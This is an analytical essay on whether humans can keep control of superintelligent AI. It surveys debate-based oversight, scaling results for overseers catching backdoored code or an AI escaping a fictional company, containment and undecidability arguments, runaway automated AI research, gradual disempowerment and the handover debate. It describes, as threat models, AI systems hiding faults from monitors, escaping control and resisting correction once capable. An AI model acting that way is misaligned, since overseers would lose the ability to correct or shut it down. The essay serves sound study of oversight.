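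For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, a round takes about 3 million multiplications, so twenty rounds take about 60 million, or 6% of what the ordinary method needs to compute the product. The bound holds for every wrong answer, as long as whoever supplied it didn't know the coin tosses in advance. It therefore applies to a superintelligence trying to pass off a false product just as it does to a careless student.

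The person using the test needs to understand why it works, but doesn't have to understand A, B, the method that produced C, or the mind that chose the method. Mathematicians are in the same position with the programs that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For tasks like these, a wide gap in ability between the checker and the finder does no harm.

Many answers cannot be checked quickly. If a chess program recommends a move as the best available, nobody knows a fast way to confirm that it is, because doing so would require examining an enormous number of possible replies. Advice about medicine or government is even harder to check, since people may disagree about what counts as correct.

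### Letting two machines argue

Scalable oversight methods aim to extend checking to such questions by letting a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, often with help from other AI systems. Some break a large task into pieces small enough for the judge to assess. Others train a model to point out mistakes in another model's work. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which answer is right.

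A simple example shows why the judge might not need to be as capable as the debaters. An AI claims that the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to a certain total, and a rival disputes it. The first AI must then state a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the rival picks a wrong one and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds only one entry is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge can therefore catch a false total with ten additions and one lookup, as long as the rival finds the error.

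Real disagreements rarely divide so neatly into small pieces. The judge must be able to assess the last piece, and the debaters must really be opponents. If they cooperated, the judge could be worse off than with no debate. Debaters might also be more persuasive on one side of a question for reasons unrelated to which side is true.

The early experiments were fairly encouraging. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But the debaters' advantage was mostly information that the judges lacked, and they could quote it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) got mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but reasoned less well. That gap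 in reasoning is closer to the one that people would face with a superintelligence.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the limits of oversight. They had AI models of varying ability play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other, the overseer, tries to prevent it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, using the chess formula. They compared these ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

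The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | What happens as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges improve, but debaters hardly change |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
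| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault that another model has put into a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | Overseers improve, but the escaping AI hardly does |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate of the four games, mainly because the judge has only two answers to choose from and would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. Someone who guesses in the other games almost never wins. In general, the estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows.

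Engels and colleagues calculated these estimates for a given gap from lines fitted to the ratings, not from direct trials. In the games with hidden faults, even the strongest attackers didn't win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure depends heavily on the fitted line. More capable attackers were more likely to write a program that still worked, but they weren't better at hiding the fault. The models were also playing roles the researchers had assigned, which may be a poor guide to how a model would act on its own aims. People might do better than the AI overseers at some of these tasks, since many of the faults would have been obvious to a human programmer.

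The estimates already allow for a strategy called nested oversight, in which people use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Whether this helps depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. Suppose that the overseer's side of a game is easier by 400 points, that extra general ability helps both sides equally, and that people want to oversee a system 800 points above their best trusted model:

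- In a single leap, the overseer is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time.
- In four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. All four must succeed, which happens about 33% of the time.
- In eight steps of 100 points, each one succeeds 85% of the time, but all eight succeed only 27% of the time.

A few intermediate steps help a lot, but each one adds another chance of failure. If neither side started with an advantage, a single leap would succeed only 1% of the time, and four steps would succeed even less often. Good oversight therefore depends on finding tasks that favour the overseer, as Freivalds's test does.

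Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to repeat the process as new systems arrive. Even if the overseer were right 99% of the time, which would be impressive by the standards of these experiments, each round would carry a 1% risk of losing control permanently. With one round a month, the chance of still being in control would drop below one half after 69 months.

The models in these games were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. Stronger models are better overseers but are also harder to oversee, and the ratings don't show which effect will be larger. Since these games, models have become able to solve more problems without visible reasoning, which has clearly made the overseer's job harder.

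### What no program can decide

Some people argue that a theorem in computer science rules out reliable checks. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953. He proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose you had a perfect test for whether a program will ever send the command to open a dam's gates. Given any harmless program P, you could write a second program that runs P and then sends the command. The second program would send the command only if P stops, so your test would tell you whether P stops.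 Turing proved that no test can do this for every program.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and asked whether a containment program could always tell in advance if the superintelligence would harm people. The instruction "run this program, then do harm" causes harm only if the program stops, so a perfect containment program would again have to solve Turing's halting problem. They concluded that such containment is impossible, even in theory.

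The proof is correct, but it rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe in some respect. Nobody needs to solve Turing's problem to know that a pocket calculator with no connection to the dam will not open the dam's gates. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. That was a great deal of work for a small program, but AI has since produced a far longer formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

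People also don't have to run every program they are offered. A cautious checker can answer "proved safe", "proved unsafe" or "don't know". If people run only the programs proved safe, the checker never has to decide the impossible cases. It will reject some harmless programs, which is a real drawback, and rivals with lower standards might run them, but this is a problem of competition rather than logic.

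The argument also has little to do with superintelligence. Rice's theorem applies equally to word processors, which people control well enough, and it would apply to any machine with unlimited memory, however unintelligent. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could decide questions about a program's behavior by checking every state, but this is impractical because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

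A better reason to doubt that people could prove an advanced AI safe is that nobody knows how to define "safe" in a form a computer can check. Klein's team could state exactly what seL4 should do, but they would have had much more trouble doing so for a system meant to give good advice.

### Knowing what to ask for

Every check compares an answer with a specification, but it doesn't show whether the specification is what people want. Suppose a clinic asks an AI to schedule its morning to minimize patients' average wait. One doctor has three patients, who need 10, 10 and 60 minutes. If the patient who needs an hour goes first, the waits are 0, 60 and 70 minutes, an average of about 43. If that patient goes last, the waits are 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. Anyone can confirm that no other order does better. In general, the average wait is lowest when the patients who need the least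 time go first, so a schedule that meets the clinic's request tends to leave the sickest patients until last.

Wiener had the same concern. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about a man who wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He also warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted. He wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

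To avoid this, the clinic's manager needs to know that sick patients take longer and that it matters when a doctor sees them, but not how the AI found its timetable. Control does seem to require some understanding of consequences and of what people value. Mathematicians needed a similar understanding to vet the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI's sentence is harder to assess because it supposes that the AI is perfectly aligned. If an AI pursues whatever people intend, they would get something different if they intended something different, so they are in control as far as their intentions reach. But they might have no way to confirm that the AI was aligned, and would then be relying on luck. OpenAI proposes a practical test to address this problem, which requires less than understanding. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,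 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Monitoring would not help where people have no intentions because they can't grasp the options. An aligned superintelligence might ask people to choose between two ways of running the world economy when no human can follow how they differ. It might still be able to explain the results, perhaps that under the first plan their grandchildren would live longer and under the second they would have more say in how they lived. People could then choose much as a patient chooses between treatments. But if the AI could not honestly summarize the most important differences in a way people could follow, it would have to guess what they would have wanted, and their own choice would matter little.

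Wiener saw a version of this problem in the relation between master and slave. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. He suspected that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes. The Greek could have done this without disobeying an order if he was the one who explained the choices to his master.

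## How human control could be lost

Vinge thought people could not avoid losing control to a superintelligence by deciding not to build one. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation gives its owners an advantage over their rivals, so in his view a ban can only change who builds one first.

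### Bans that held, more or less

Countries have sometimes given up a weapon even though a rival might keep it, so competition does not always work like this. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and most countries have since joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. This cheating fits Vinge's argument, but the argument also implies that rivals will follow, and the United States did not restart its own programme when it found out.

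Nuclear test bans have a similarly mixed record. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept to this, but then carried out more tests underground than they had in the atmosphere. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never come into force. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, and seismic stations detected all six of its tests.

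The third case is editing human embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no wave of imitators followed. This restraint may not last. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to find out whether doctors could edit embryos safely.

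These bans had advantages that a ban on superintelligence would lack. Germs are poor weapons because they act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. The main nuclear powers had already tested their weapons many times, and a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Parents who had a child's genes edited for intelligence would have to wait twenty years to see if it had worked. Better AI, by contrast, is useful to companies and armies almost immediately, and a rival may not be able to detect a new training method.

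Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a voluntary halt would fail for much the same reasons. Armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and no country could verify that the others had stopped. But they expect fear of sabotage to restrain countries. A country that saw a rival nearing dominance could hack the rival's data centres or even bomb them, so no country would dare to seek it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would be dangerous, since a country might strike by mistake. But it exposes a gap in Vinge's argument, because whoever ignores a ban gets the technology first only if nobody stops them.

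Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who argues that military technology is not inevitable. Inventing a technology opens a door, but people decide both whether to open it and whether to walk through it.

Vinge's claim has no deadline either. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks a ban on superintelligence. The ban will almost certainly fail eventually, as Vinge says, but it is more likely than not to last 34 years. People could use that time to work out how to choose the "initial conditions" that he thought they were free to set. The record of past bans doesn't support his claim that the singularity must come if it can, though it does suggest that a ban on something as profitable as AI would be unusually hard to maintain.

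### Research that outruns correction

Humans could lose control suddenly if AI takes over AI research and sets off something like Good's intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. In theory, these would do the work of a million researchers. Experiments and limited computing time would slow research, so the overall gain might be much smaller, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

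People could lose control in the following steps:

1. AI does more and more of the research, until people only choose its general direction.
2. New generations of AI arrive faster, and each is more capable than the last.
3. One generation has a fault that its makers' tests miss, such as a goal slightly different from the one they intended. It helps to train the next generation, which inherits the fault.
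4. People discover the fault, but by then the latest systems are capable enough to resist correction and have the access they need to do so.
5. People try to return to an earlier, safer system and fail.

The third and fourth steps depend on timing. If a new generation takes a year to develop and people need three months to find and fix a serious fault, they can finish well before the next generation arrives. If development becomes ten times faster, a new generation arrives about every five weeks, so two more will have arrived before the fix is ready. AI could speed up the repairs as well, but people would then be relying on systems that might share the fault.

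Anthropic itself warns that occasional misalignments could build on one another, becoming more common and harder to understand, "until we lose control of them", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

The fourth and fifth steps need more than fast research. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that intelligence has little effect on the world without the means to act. They also consider how freely a system can act without approval, what it can access, how long it can keep going and how well it can plan against opposition. An AI that designed brilliant successors on an isolated computer might lack most of these abilities, but a company that wanted the benefits of automated research would have reasons to grant them.

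Hendrycks and colleagues judge that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards. They have good reason to worry, because existing safeguards are not very reliable and nobody can practice the later stages without risking an actual loss of control. But these reasons don't establish how likely that loss is, which depends heavily on whether people would stop at the first sign of trouble.

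Competition could make people less willing to stop. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that three in a million was the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race for superintelligence might accept a risk above 10% if they thought they would otherwise lose. If three countries each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27%.

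### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

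One obvious weakness is that Claude was judging Claude. Another is that the estimate measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If the 26% had once taken up 26% of the company's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the same research would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people still spend time supervising.

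In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The AI Futures Project later used METR's estimates to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is consistent with Anthropic's view.

The trend is steeper than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Researchers must also decide what to try next, which is harder to hand over than writing code. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make better choices than human researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025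 to 64% in April 2026. The article also cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months previously. Task length therefore grows eightfold in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the earlier rate.

People also leave much of the supervision to machines. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's AI agents made over a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic system blocked about one action in 47,000 before it took effect. Another system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week that raise some concern and passes roughly 50 of them to staff. This may be a sensible use of staff time, but they would probably learn of a fault only if the monitoring systems detected it.

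None of this is AI that runs the whole research cycle by itself. The first step of the sudden route is well under way at Anthropic, but the case for the later steps still rests on argument.

### Institutions that need people

People could also lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this might happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI where it works better. They define gradual disempowerment as the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

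According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because voters and customers can reward or punish them, and partly because institutions can't function without human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and officials. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that did without people.

People are on both sides of most transactions. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A café, for example, serves people who earned their money by doing useful work for others. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human judgement will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers can also copy an AI instantly, and they don't pay social security contributions for it. Students may stop training for jobs that they expect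 AI to take, which would make people even less able to compete.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

People might still live comfortably off investments or payments from the state. Suppose people consume 70 of every 100 units the economy produces. If their consumption triples while the economy grows a hundredfold, they consume 210 units out of 10,000. They are much richer, but only about 2% of what the economy produces now goes to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

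Owning shares may not protect people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, since the aristocrats lost power to other humans and mostly stayed rich. But it shows that those who own the most at the start of a rapid change may not direct what follows.

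Culture has depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. This was a weak safeguard, as the history of fanatical movements shows, but it limited the damage. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea might survive without human followers.

A small example is "Sydney", a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained later models on data that included these texts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm and spread because it fascinated people, so the example shows only that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems through what people publish.

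A culture can also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible human future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them.

States have depended heavily on people. Governments that wanted taxes and soldiers had reasons to educate their citizens and give them rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police sometimes refuse. If AI produced most of the wealth, did most of the administration and staffed the security forces, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on what to propose, how to draft it and what existing law meant.

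The best evidence for this comes from "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. They rely less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them. Norway is one clear exception, since it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the order matters. But Norway still needed its people to work, staff its ministries and serve in its army, and there has not yet been a state that needed its people for none of these things.

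### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stopped serving people, taxing AI profits and sharing them out would not remove the problem, because citizens who once funded the state would then depend on its payments. The state would have power over them just as they lost their economic power over it. Asking the state to protect human culture from AI would similarly let it decide what people may say and hear. Giving voters more direct power would help only if AI-driven media had not already shaped what they wanted.

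Influence in one area helps in gaining influence in others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same means and a similar motive, and humans could lose control without anyone planning it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same erosion but focus more on why people couldn't reverse it. A company lets AI write emails, then run projects, and eventually manage supply chains too complicated for any person. Once its competitors do the same, it needs still more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes as unthinkable as switching off the power grid. Armies face even more pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Each decision in this sequence may be sensible for whoever makes it, and none gives up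 control by itself.

A gradual loss of control could make a sudden one more dangerous. A society that couldn't function without AI would find it much harder to shut down a system that had started to go wrong. Faster AI research would in turn leave people less time to notice the control they were giving up.

### The resistance these accounts leave out

In August 2026, Jedlička objected that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a related account, include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Societies usually react when technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may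 be good at organising. People whose incomes depend on AI would defend it, so Jedlička expects political conflict between the two groups rather than the smooth decline that the gradual accounts describe.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. A process that works through each country's own institutions seems unlikely to have the same result everywhere.

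Expectations about AI can also affect whether people lose control of it. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A forecast that people will lose control to AI could instead provoke them into preventing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the course of society that is caused by anticipating superhuman AI and may happen before such AI exists.

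This is a fair criticism of the gradual accounts as forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that people could take, but they say little about who would fight for them. The criticism is weaker against the underlying mechanism. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and revolts can succeed when soldiers refuse to fire. If AI replaces both workers and soldiers, resistance has to win before the replacement has gone very far.

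The machine-breakers are also a discouraging precedent, since the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the machines stayed. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks, and that people could still lose control permanently. His argument suggests that a smooth and uniform loss of control is less likely, but it doesn't settle who would win the conflicts that took its place.

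Differences between countries in how much control people keep might not last either. A country that kept people in charge at some cost to its economy could become less powerful than one that didn't. Global influence might then shift to the countries whose citizens had the least say in how they were run.

### AI that warns people or speaks for them

In the gradual account, individual AI systems may do more or less what their users ask. An obvious reply is that if people had AI that really served them, they could ask it whether they were losing control, and it would tell them. It could read every bill before parliament, explain which ones would be hard to undo, and suggest what to do about them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with negotiations too fast for humans.

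Such warnings would help if people were losing control because they hadn't noticed. They would help less if everyone had noticed and nobody could afford to stop. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to let AI run their industry and armed forces, and rate the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
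| **A hands over to AI** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by handing over control, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 3. An honest adviser could explain this to both governments, but their incentives would stay the same. AI could do more by helping them design an agreement that each could check, so that neither had to fear being the only one to keep it. Whether that would work depends on the same verification problems that a ban on superintelligence faces.

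A delegate also needs something to bargain with. Even a brilliant lawyer can do little for a client who has no legal rights and nothing to offer the other side. Companies and governments would have their own AI, which might serve them just as faithfully and run on far more computing power. Delegates would therefore be most useful while people still had votes that counted, property, and work that others needed. During that time, delegates could secure rights that didn't depend on people staying useful.

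This reply is a reason for hope, and it weakens the claim that gradual disempowerment would follow even if companies solved alignment. It does not refute the claim, because each AI system could serve its users well while society as a whole still treats its members badly. Arms races already have this pattern, since officials can all serve their own countries loyally and the countries still end up worse off.

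### When a loss is permanent

People already depend on many things that they couldn't do without, and they have delegated many important decisions. Neither amounts to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, and they must have no realistic means of ever getting it back. A temporary loss of control doesn't qualify, however complete it is. Some familiar cases show the difference:

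| Situation | Example | Who decides | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A city that relies on its power grid | People, through companies and regulators | They can replace the operator or change the rules |
| Delegation | An independent central bank that sets interest rates | Experts at the bank | The legislature can change the law |
| Interruption | Japan under Allied occupation, 1945–1952 | The occupiers | A peace treaty restored Japan's sovereignty |
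| Permanent disempowerment | No case yet for humanity as a whole | AI, or nobody | None that people could realistically use |

Writers on gradual disempowerment sometimes fail to distinguish a permanent loss of control from one that would be very hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", and Hendrycks and colleagues write of "irreversible entanglement", but much of what they describe could be reversed, though only with great hardship. A society that could recover control only by living through ten years of poverty would still have a choice, though a terrible one. To show that the loss was permanent, one would need to explain why people could not recover control even if they were willing to accept the hardship.

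A small yearly chance of regaining control can add up to a large one if it stays roughly constant rather than shrinking towards zero. If people had a 1% chance each year, they would probably succeed within 69 years. If the chance started at 1% but halved every year, their total chance of ever succeeding would be only about 2%. The two situations would look almost identical in the first year.

People's ability to take back control would likely shrink over time. Those who remembered how to run things would die, and AI would probably keep improving. Security systems that could stop an uprising today could presumably stop a larger one later. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions would also have little incentive to pay for rebuilding human expertise when AI already did the work better. In his simulations, safeguards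 such as a right to contest decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. He built the mechanisms that produce this result into the simulations, so the dates are not evidence about when it might happen.

People might also regain control. AI systems could break down or fight one another, or those in power could decide to give authority back, as Japan's occupiers did. In the last case, people would depend on someone else's goodwill, but they would still regain control if the authority was really returned.

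A posthuman era would not have to be permanent. If superhuman minds drove events for fifty years and people then regained control, those fifty years would have been a posthuman era, but people would not have been permanently disempowered. Whether people lost control through a sudden failure, a slow decline or a deliberate handover would not affect how hard it would be to regain, if the minds that held it were equally able to keep it in each case.

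## Whether people should keep control or hand it over

People could also deliberately transfer authority over society's direction to AI, which is called a handover. In the autumn of 2026, an argument about handovers spread from AI researchers in San Francisco to newspapers and governments. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes someone who builds AI at a large company casually telling her that he could see no future for humanity other than a handover once superintelligence arrived. She recalls that he did not want this outcome but thought it much better than everybody dying.

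### The case for handover

The blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known defence of handover, "Against Against Handover", in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to treat as one. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer, a view that almost everyone in AI safety rejects. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

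Alexander treats the state as a service, and people may automate services. People want courts and protection from violence much as they want electricity, and few mind when machines take over part of the work of supplying electricity.

He describes five versions of handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. They range from an AI that acts as a limited guardian to one that rules completely. "Kemalist" presumably refers to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments several times. Such an AI would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only to protect the constitution. In the God version, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers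 this version.

Only some of these versions would begin a posthuman era. People under a guardian AI could still change their taxes or schools, as long as the guardian kept to its limits. They could not change the constitution against its judgement, and it might interpret its duty broadly, as the Turkish generals did. Under the God version, people's wishes would matter only if the AI chose to consider them. An argument for a guardian therefore gives little support to the God version.

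Successionists accept that AI might replace humanity altogether. Teslo's main example is "The Silicon Man", in which Ginevra Lily Davis writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. Elon Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk now calls the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

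Teslo writes that she can say little to people who welcome human extinction, but their argument has a gap. If superintelligent machines would do wonderful things among the stars, that would be a reason to build them. It would be a reason for people to disappear only if the galaxy had no room for both, which is hard to believe. Successionists would also have to show that the machines had lives worth caring about. Bostrom imagines a society of brilliant modules in which nobody is conscious, which suggests that intelligence alone may not be enough.

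### Consent and self-determination

Teslo objects that even a happy handover would leave people comfortable but no longer deciding their civilisation's direction, like the citizens of Banks's Culture. She doesn't see what democracy would mean under this arrangement, or at what point most of humanity would consent to it. She also finds almost no satisfying answers to how people would remain useful to one another once AI did the work. Since AI developers warn that their work might kill everyone, she thinks they owe the public a clearer account of the future that is supposed to justify the risk.

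In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues that every mind, human or artificial, is a coalition of wills that struggle with one another, so neither a person nor humanity has a single will for an AI to carry out. He also argues that any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Zhou concludes that nobody should trust one power with authority over everyone, and he states that he does not consent.

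He also reports that when he gives Claude Fable 5.2 his unpublished essays, it often identifies him as the author, because he has spent years developing his own style. But more and more of the talks, videos and emails he comes across sound to him like Claude. This sameness arose because many people separately chose the convenient option, not because anyone imposed it. Each choice made the general result a little worse.

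Zhou says that perfect alignment is impossible because no complex mind is even aligned with itself. That may be true, but it would count against any ruler, and people still let judges with mixed motives decide cases. His point about permanent losers is stronger. Someone who loses an election can campaign again in a few years, which is largely why losers put up with the result.

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, asked his audience to reject what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that AI is bound to take over from people in directing society. He said that people in the industry agree on this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they all think it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

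The published version, Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's. It opens with the security flaws that AI had found that month in core internet infrastructure. Ball expects one such emergency after another. Governments will probably make much of their AI policy during them, so he wants people to think about the longer term as well.

People who believe that nobody can prevent something have little reason to try, so the belief may help to bring it about, though it might still be correct. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known as "roon", who finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle but observes that the organisations most committed to AI have done best for decades. Roon adds that these organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals. This resembles gradual disempowerment,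 and it could be true without making a handover desirable. Mowshowitz also quotes Teslo's remark that some AI developers want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

### The dispute over Anthropic

On 25 November the news site Axios linked these ideas to Anthropic. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported a common view at the company that people should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said a consensus had formed among "some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The other employees could all disagree, so this tells us little about how widespread the view is.

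Mills also collected public statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI, though society would need time to adapt.
- That month he also said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans.
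- In an essay the same year, he described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks makes sense to reward in people. He added that people's own values might determine how it did this.

He had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company slide from several years ago described the future the company hoped for less carefully, as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

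Rival executives had already publicly opposed the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *The New York Times* that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and that people might lose control by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agree that people should keep control but differ about the risks and safeguards.

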